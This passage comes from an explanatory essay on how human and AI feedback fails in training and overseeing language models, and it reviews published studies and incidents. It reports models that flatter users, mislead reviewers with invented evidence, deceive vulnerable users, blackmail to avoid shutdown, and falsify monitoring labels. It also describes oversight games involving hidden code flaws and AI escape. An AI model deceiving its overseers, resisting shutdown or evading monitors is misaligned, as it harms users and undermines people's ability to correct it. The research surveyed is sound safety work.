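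OpenAI monitored the model for two days, including through user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that it was not behaving as it should. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Both sides of the release decision relied on human judgment, so using more human input would not have settled it. Counting people would have favored the users, and a larger trial of the same kind would probably have given the same answer with a smaller margin of error. OpenAI needed to decide which judgment was better evidence about what it cared about, and it had no measurement of sycophancy to help.

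Several of the changes OpenAI promised address this directly. The company said it would block a release over behavior problems even when user trials looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

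Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels favor agreement more when users judge answers to their own prompts. A user who believes a false claim will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, while a separate reviewer may not share the belief. The large gap in the Chatbot Arena labels fits this conjecture, but nobody has yet tested it by having both kinds of reviewer judge the same answers.

### When reviewers cannot check the answer

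Besides sycophancy, a model can win undeserved approval by arguing well for a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) is the best-known controlled study of this. One task was to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) by choosing between two options and defending the choice. The other was to write a program that solved a given problem. The researchers knew the right answers to the reading questions and had thorough tests for the programs.

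Researchers trained one model for a reading task and another for a programming task, and asked people to judge each model's outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Reviewers earned more for correct judgments.

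The reading model trained against two different reward models. One had learned from judgments on this type of question, and the other from general Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers relied on a few simple tests. After training, the models were barely more correct, if at all, but people approved of them more:

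| Task | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reviewers put in as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. The reading model now invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on writing and running tests, and the programs often passed all of them.

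Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Reviewers accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after approval-based training. On the reading task, the reward didn't encourage good explanations, so the model's arguments were often unconvincing and many reviewers marked themselves unsure. Approval had risen without a gain in quality under approval-based training, so it was a poor measure of quality in both cases.

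The reading experiments had a serious flaw, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiments' code and found that the model received only the beginning of each passage during training. In 86–88% of cases, this did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, but it could still reward arguments that sounded good.

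Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original model had stayed near 50%. When they removed the passage text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The programming code had a milder version of the fault, cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, because real reviewers can't check everything either.

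The human results are still some evidence, because the reviewers had the passages and accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the reading experiments show what happens when a model trains on approval from a judge that cannot check its answers, so they are weak evidence about a normal RLHF system, whose reward model can see the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They think the case for this is much stronger when the feedback comes from users than when it comes from hired reviewers.

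### Whether stronger models exploit approval more

Some models learn to exploit small gaps between approval and quality. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users.

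That experiment shows a risk of optimizing for users' ratings, but it doesn't establish that stronger models are worse. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sycophancy increased with model size. Their formula suggests the opposite in some cases, since the factor p · (1 − p) is tiny when the base policy is knowledgeable enough that it rarely agrees with false claims. With the earlier 60% preference, training with β = 1 raises a 1% rate of agreement only to 1.5%. Knowledge doesn't fully protect a model, though, because training with β = 0.1 would raise the rate to 37%.

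Tests of newer models show no steady trend in either direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, more than 3,000 prompts designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Their sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for the small, older GPT-4o mini and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. Sycophancy has persisted into 2026, but some capable models show very little of it, at least on tests like these.

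A stronger model is better at finding both persuasive answers and correct ones. Which kind training encourages depends on whether reviewers can tell them apart. In Chandna and colleagues' repeat of the reading experiment, telling the truth became the easier way to earn reward once the model could read the passage. Most sycophancy tests use claims that the testers already know to be false, so low scores are only weak evidence that a model won't be sycophantic about work that nobody can easily check.

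### Better human signals

If the problem lies in what people approve of at first glance, developers could keep using human feedback but ask for better judgments. Wen and colleagues saw gains when they trained on true correctness, which suggests that this can work, since the correct answers for their reading task came from several people who had no time limit. Sharma and colleagues compared the Claude 2 reward model with an ideal one that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, each selected the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75% of the answers selected by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected by the ideal one.

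Both comparisons assume that every label is correct, which expert reviewers can't guarantee. The GPT-4o testers noticed that something was wrong but did not identify it. Their judgment was still a better guide than the user trial, which is some evidence for letting experts veto an update even when they can't fully explain their objection. But this is only one case, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise similar concerns about updates that turn out to be fine.

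Another approach corrects the reward and leaves the labels unchanged. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, and prove that it otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by choosing facts selectively. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

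The most direct evidence for a better signal concerns delayed judgments. When people rate advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes this influence by showing reviewers a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In one example, a chatbot tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution when it does not. An immediate rating rewards the sale, while hindsight feedback, given after the shopper discovers the truth, penalizes it.

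A language model played the shoppers and reviewers during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting chatbots with 200 people, who shopped for a product with a required feature. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product had the feature. Buyers could then return it. The researchers also scored how well each decision served the participant, giving −1 for a product that lacked the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

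| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the participant | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so collecting more of them would not have shown which chatbot was better. A single later rating from the same people clearly distinguished the two. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgment can matter more than the number of judgments when the outcome is simple and arrives within minutes.

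It is less clear how well the method extends to medical advice or changes to large pieces of software, whose consequences may take years to appear. Developers can't wait that long for a label. Simulation avoids the wait, and Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive, as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome. But if the simulator leaves out a bad consequence, the reviewer won't know to mark the advice down. OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction has a related weakness, because a user who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied with it.

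## What AI reviewers contribute and which errors they share

In the hindsight experiment, AI reviewers replaced people during training. This is cheap and seems to reduce quality only slightly on ordinary tasks. It is less clear whether an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model it helps train. If it does, training rewards those mistakes, and more labels from the same reviewer won't reveal them.

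### AI labels compared with human labels

Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers in 438 comparisons, about half of them written to be difficult. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned step by step first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. They then trained an assistant on AI labels for harm, and crowd-workers found it less harmful than assistants trained only on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections to harmful requests, while the older assistant often gave a stock reply like "I can't answer that".

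But the comparison gave the AI labels an advantage. The human labels came from a period when crowd-workers simply chose the less harmful answer, and evasive answers are rarely harmful. By the time of the final test, Bai and colleagues were telling crowd-workers to prefer answers that explained the assistant's objection. Labels from human reviewers with the newer instructions might have produced an equally good assistant. After too much training on AI labels, the assistant also became overly harsh or added boilerplate assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

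Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner test at Google. They trained small models on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless ones. For each task, one model learned from human labels and another from the labels of a much larger model, PaLM 2 L. People then ranked the outputs. Since people tend to favor longer answers, Lee and colleagues also estimated what the results would have been at equal length:

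| Share of comparisons won by the first model | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful answers | Helpful answers, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against base policy | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against base policy | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On the third task, people rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the base policy.

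PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label on 78% of the summary comparisons. Two people agree on 73–77% of comparisons in the same dataset, so the AI reviewer predicted one person's choice about as well as another person would have. Lee and colleagues estimated that its labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

A much weaker reviewer also worked. When Lee and colleagues used a labeler the same size as the model being trained, it agreed with people on only 63% of summary comparisons. Its choices also depended heavily on order. When they swapped the two summaries, it chose the same position 56% of the time, so they collected each label in both orders and averaged the results. The trained model still beat the base policy 68% of the time, not significantly worse than the 71% with the large labeler. This fits the earlier finding that a reward model can average out random mistakes.

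Lee and colleagues also tried a direct variant with no reward model. The AI reviewer scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the reviewer gives each. The resulting model beat the base policy on 74% of summaries, and people preferred it to ordinary RLAIF with the same small labeler 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the base policy's answers and becomes out of date as the main model changes, while a direct reviewer judges the current answers. For helpful conversation, the reviewer and the base policy were the same model, and the trained version still beat the original 66% of the time.

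Adding AI labels to human labels brought no benefit. A model trained on both beat the base policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues think other ways of combining the labels might work better.

This is good evidence that AI reviewers can stand in for ordinary human reviewers on tasks that people can judge. Human preference was the measure of success throughout, so the results provide no evidence about answers that people judge badly. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where bias in the AI labels could do serious harm.

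### Gains that came from weak starting data

An AI reviewer can also look more useful than it is if the base policy learned from poor examples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that many open models had first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from the judgments of GPT-4, a stronger model. Some of the improvement might have come simply from the switch to GPT-4.

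They tested this by training several open models on the same prompts in different ways. Learning from GPT-4's judgments improved most of the models that had imitated GPT-3.5, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points on a standard test. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better, and further training on GPT-4's judgments improved them little or not at all. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

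The test should have favored the judgments, because the same model gave them and graded the final results, using the same instructions. Sharma, Keh and colleagues suggest that the comparisons contained too few good answers. They illustrate this with an artificial problem that has 100 possible answers. A weak student mostly gives answers around the 40th percentile in quality, while a strong teacher's are mostly around the 80th. Labels on 500,000 pairs of the student's answers improve the student, but it remains well below a model that imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers, because a reviewer can only choose between the answers it sees.

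This is probably only part of the explanation. In a further experiment, Mistral 7B scored 71.1 after learning from comparisons that included its own answers and 68.5 when they included answers by a weaker model, Llama 7B. Llama 7B scored 45.0 with its own answers and 47.6 with Mistral's. The scores depended far more on which model was trained than on whose answers it learned from, which suggests that some models are less able to benefit from this kind of training.

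The study suggests that a developer with access to a strong AI system should consider asking it for answers before labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues warn against applying this to people, who may find a detailed answer tiring to write but easy to recognize. The study doesn't undermine Lee and colleagues' comparison of RLAIF with RLHF, since both methods started from the same base policy. A stronger teacher also can't easily explain the gain when the reviewer and the base policy were the same model.

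### What Anthropic's training on reasons carried over

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* describes how the company used its own models to correct a particular fault. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models acting as agents had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of runs, on average over three such tests. Anthropic trained it on different sets of example conversations:

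| Examples | Size in tokens | Misbehavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Users asking for advice on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice conversations are the most interesting because the user faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. They used about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of near-copies of the tests but worked as well, and they gave better results on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior.

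Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the advice, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. Without the final rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19%, close to where it started. A model with a known fault can therefore help produce training data that largely removes the fault, if it has a written standard to apply.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts did not target blackmail. The benefit persisted after further reinforcement learning.

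Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the tests reduced misbehavior on those tests but not on the separate assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. After training on the constitution documents, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Anthropic does not expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards, and it acknowledges that its tests may miss other kinds of harmful behavior.

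Anthropic tried using the reward model from its RLHF training to choose which examples to keep. This worked even worse than having an AI reviewer remove the examples of bad behavior, the method that reached 15%. Anthropic believes that the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in these situations.

### Why reviewer and model make the same mistakes

Two AI systems can share a mistake because they learned from much the same text. If a false claim is common on the web, both may have learned it. An AI reviewer may also favor answers written the way it would write them, and several studies have found that language models rate their own outputs too highly. The two systems may also share mistakes because one was trained on the other's outputs or both were built from the same earlier model.

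Such relations are now common within a single company. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 partly on text generated by other models, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, worries that most of the published safety assessment of that model consists of Claude evaluating Claude. A blind spot shared by Claude models could affect the standard a new model is trained to meet, its training data and its safety assessment.

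Using a reviewer from another company seems an obvious remedy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that it is only a partial one. They first needed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement won't do, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, is

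κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option. The expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) · m

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than their accuracy predicts. Positive values mean that they share more mistakes, up to a maximum of 1.

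For yes-or-no questions, κ has a simple consequence. Suppose that a reviewer and a model are equally accurate, with accuracy a, and that the reviewer approves any answer it would have given itself. Then it misses this share of the model's mistakes:

(1 − a) + κ · a

If the model and the reviewer are both 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer misses 10% of the model's mistakes. With κ = 0.5, it misses 55%. As both become more accurate, the share it misses approaches κ, so greater accuracy alone will not make the reviewer good at catching the mistakes that remain. Greater accuracy does make shared mistakes rarer. With κ still at 0.5, two models that are 99% accurate share a mistake on about 0.5% of questions, compared with 5.5% for two that are 90% accurate.

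To see whether similarity affects real judgments, Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity (κ). Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because more accurate models tend to resemble good judges and also deserve higher marks. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

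A reviewer that differs from the model can also teach it more. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion that had already been trained on the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' average of 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had overlapped less. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

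The trained models also avoided many of their supervisors' errors. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the larger model could answer when trained on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the larger model still answered 72% of these questions correctly. Shared errors do the most damage where the larger model lacks the knowledge to correct them.

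The most worrying result is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by comparing 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among instruction-trained models. If it continues, a panel of AI reviewers from several companies will be less useful than its size suggests. In the yes-or-no case, κ equals the correlation that determines the reviewers' effective number, so with κ = 0.5 even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only two independent reviewers.

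All of this evidence is correlational, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. A proper experiment would need to make one model less similar to another without also making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that. Goel and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. I expect some overlap among the 2026 models too, but its size is unknown.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the model

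A developer training its most advanced model may have no trusted reviewer of equal ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how an overseer's chances depend on how far behind it is. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings work as in chess:

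P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating and H is the opponent's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena. They assume that skill at a game is flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rises in a straight line once it can, and levels off when there is nothing more to gain. The slope of the middle part shows how much extra general ability helps in each role. The last column below gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when its opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability:

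| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Helps both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Helps the opponent much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Helps the overseer, not the opponent | 9.4% |

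The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Encouragingly, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained no advantage over the judge, perhaps because each debater faced an opponent who could expose a bad argument. This held on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth, ability made little difference to either side. Engels and colleagues also note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of arguing honestly against each other.

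Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to reviewing an AI system's real work, and it is also where the opponent benefited most from extra ability. Stronger models did better because they more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they hid working flaws better, so their advantage might shrink once nearly every attempt works.

A developer could also divide a large gap into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. In the simplest case, where a point of general ability adds one point to the rating in either role, the chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is

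[ 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)) ]ⁿ

Here D is the total gap in general ability and A is the overseer's head start, meaning its rating advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. With a gap of 800 points, the results are:

| Steps | Head start of 600 points | No head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

Each extra step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail, so whether extra steps help depends on whether the game favors the overseer. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where ability helps the overseer more than it helps the opponent, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps a single step is best, but its chance of success is poor.

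The percentages should not be read as forecasts for real training, because the games were simple, the researchers told the opponents to be deceptive, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. In a real chain, one overseer might pass its blind spot to the next. The chain would also need a first overseer that people had good reason to trust.

### The circularity objection

David Krueger, in *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, calls this last requirement a "chicken-and-egg" problem. When people approve a new system with the help of an AI assistant, their approval is good evidence only if the assistant is safe. If they approved that assistant with the help of an earlier one, the same question arises about the earlier one. The argument is like a mathematical induction, in which each case follows from the one before, and Krueger objects that nobody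 has established the first case.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented case studies of misbehavior by frontier models from several developers. In one, a model falsified labels meant for AI monitoring. A developer can estimate how often a reviewer makes honest mistakes by giving it items with known answers, but this check may fail if the reviewer gives false labels only in certain cases.

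Krueger would rather train AI systems for simpler tasks that people feel able to judge without AI help. He also suggests using assisted and unassisted human judgments as two separate filters, and deploying a system only if it passes both, so that a bad assistant could not get a system approved on its own. The drawbacks are that developers could deploy only systems that people can judge unaided, and that a sufficiently persuasive system might pass both filters.

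One commenter on the post replied that the main danger comes from building very capable systems at all. The commenter argued that if developers build them anyway but can train them only on results they can observe in the world, the systems will be good at manipulating those results. Krueger answered that efforts to limit model size and to limit what models do would probably succeed or fail together. The commenter's argument is a reason to work on AI assistance, but it doesn't supply the missing first case.

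A more direct reply is to begin with work that people can check, so that they don't have to take the first AI assistants on trust. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes automating empirical safety research first, because experiments are easier to evaluate than conceptual arguments. Those automated researchers could then test and improve the methods for overseeing everything else. The difficulty is moving from work that people can check to work that they can't. Jan Leike says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that researchers don't really know how well the proposed oversight methods work.

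The objection is also somewhat weaker if an assistant can be useful without being fully safe. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, helped correct its own misbehavior. But people had already found the fault, built tests for it and supplied a written standard before Claude rewrote anything. We can't tell from the experiment whether an imperfect assistant would help with a fault nobody had noticed, especially one it shared.

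## Whether people still add accuracy when AI rates better

A person who is less accurate than an AI reviewer can still improve the AI's labels by being right on some of the items the AI gets wrong. Complementarity means that combining human and AI judgments gives more accurate results than using either alone. This is possible only if people and AI systems make different mistakes and there is some way to tell whose answer to use on each item.

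The overlap between their mistakes sets a ceiling. If every item has one human answer and one AI answer, and a perfect judge picks between them, then

best possible accuracy = AI accuracy + share of items where the AI is wrong and the person is right

If the AI is right on 90% of items and a person is right on a third of the rest, a perfect method of choosing between their labels would reach about 93% accuracy. This holds however badly the person does on the items the AI gets right. Real methods are imperfect, though, and sometimes replace a correct AI label with a wrong human one.

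### Routing by the AI's confidence

A simple method is to accept the AI's label when the AI is confident and ask people otherwise. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the fact-checking study mentioned earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in answer to real users. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the truth.

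The AI reviewer was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and judged whether each claim was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence, which could range from 50% to 100%, was the share of the remaining attempts that gave this verdict.

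The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. A group of 475 online participants, working without its help, reached 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote, which is still below the AI.) The researchers then used the human majority wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or less, which covered 280 sentences. The middle row below follows from the other two:

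| Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People found the 280 sentences harder too, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. The gain from routing is the share of items that go to people, multiplied by people's lead over the AI on those items:

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) / 1,918 = 0.016

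That is about 30 more correct labels, or 1.6 percentage points, which takes accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Confidence-based routing still gave people no chance to correct about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, because the AI's confidence on those sentences was above the threshold. Even if people had rated every sentence they received correctly, overall accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. Sending them more sentences would have exposed more of the AI's mistakes, but beyond a certain point people would have introduced more errors than they removed.

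The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 1.6 points is probably a slight overestimate. Accuracy also exceeded the AI's alone at a range of other thresholds, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Showing raters the AI's work

An AI assistant might help people with the difficult sentences even though it is less accurate on them than they are. To find out, the DeepMind researchers divided a new set of participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences, counting each person's ratings separately:

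| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row. It is a clear case of over-reliance, meaning that when the assistant is wrong, people do worse with it than without it. Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score also over-relied on the verdict, even though they could see that the score was low. A bonus of an hour's pay for accurate work did not solve the problem.

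Quotations without a verdict helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. However, because nine kinds were tested, there was about a one-in-ten chance that at least one would appear this effective even if none worked. Another group read two AI-written arguments, one for each verdict, and did no better than the unassisted group. The researchers suggest that these raters may have stopped paying attention because they had so much to read.

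In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, the majority vote of people who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% for the original unassisted raters. But the follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

A later round supports that suspicion. Unassisted raters from the same pool, now more experienced, were individually right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing with their majority votes was 90.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% when raters saw the quotations, not a significant improvement. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered their individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still beat the AI alone by 2.6 points, but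 assistance no longer helped. On this task, practice may give raters most of the benefit that the assistant did.

### A wider test with almost no gain

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on other kinds of work. Rishub Jain, a co-lead author of the DeepMind study, also directed this one. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, logic puzzles, fact-finding and transcripts of AI systems that might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini was the AI, and 420 online participants answered without its help.

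The researchers dropped one source because the AI answered 98% of its questions correctly. They set the routing thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and measured the results on the other 952, which avoids the DeepMind study's problem of using the same data for both. On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, the human majority 49.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%.

A gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was far too small to distinguish it from zero. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that always chose the right answer when either had it would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The rule they used achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain.

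The AI's confidence was a poor guide here to which questions people should answer, partly because a question that is hard for the AI can be just as hard for people. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority was right 35.2% of the time. Sending all of them to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. In the DeepMind study, people were almost 11 points more accurate than the AI on the corresponding sentences.

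Results on the fact-finding questions were much closer to those on the DeepMind sentences. On the 20 questions where the AI was least confident, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. Routing raised accuracy across all 180 fact-finding questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6 points as in the earlier study. The gain comes from only three questions, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the type of task explains much of the difference between the two studies. An ordinary person with a search engine can look up a fact that an AI is unsure of, but not the solution to a new chemistry problem. All 12 fact-finding questions that only people got right needed just one lookup. Experts might have added more accuracy, but neither study tested them as raters.

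The AI's confidence was useless on the deception questions, which matter most for safety, because its wrong verdicts were about as likely as its right ones to have the higher confidence. But people and the AI often made different mistakes. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor sometimes tried to manipulate a student. People noticed when the tutor was trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Assigning social manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI might work better than relying on confidence, though this set had only 60 test transcripts.

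Disagreement is not always a sign of useful human skill, however. In another set of transcripts, AI agents carried out office tasks, and some also secretly did something harmful. People and the AI disagreed on about 60% of these transcripts, but people were right on only 42% and the AI on 58%. Calling every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67%. The labels may partly explain these low scores, because Xu and colleagues counted an agent as innocent if it had not completed its hidden task, which could include agents that tried and failed.

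They also tested two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

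In the other kind of assistance, the AI split each question into smaller ones, and people answered only those the AI was unsure about. This helped with chains of facts but failed on every deception question, because the AI split up the wrong problem. When a tutor giving gardening advice tried to get a student to click a malicious link, the AI produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

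### Teams in which a person decides

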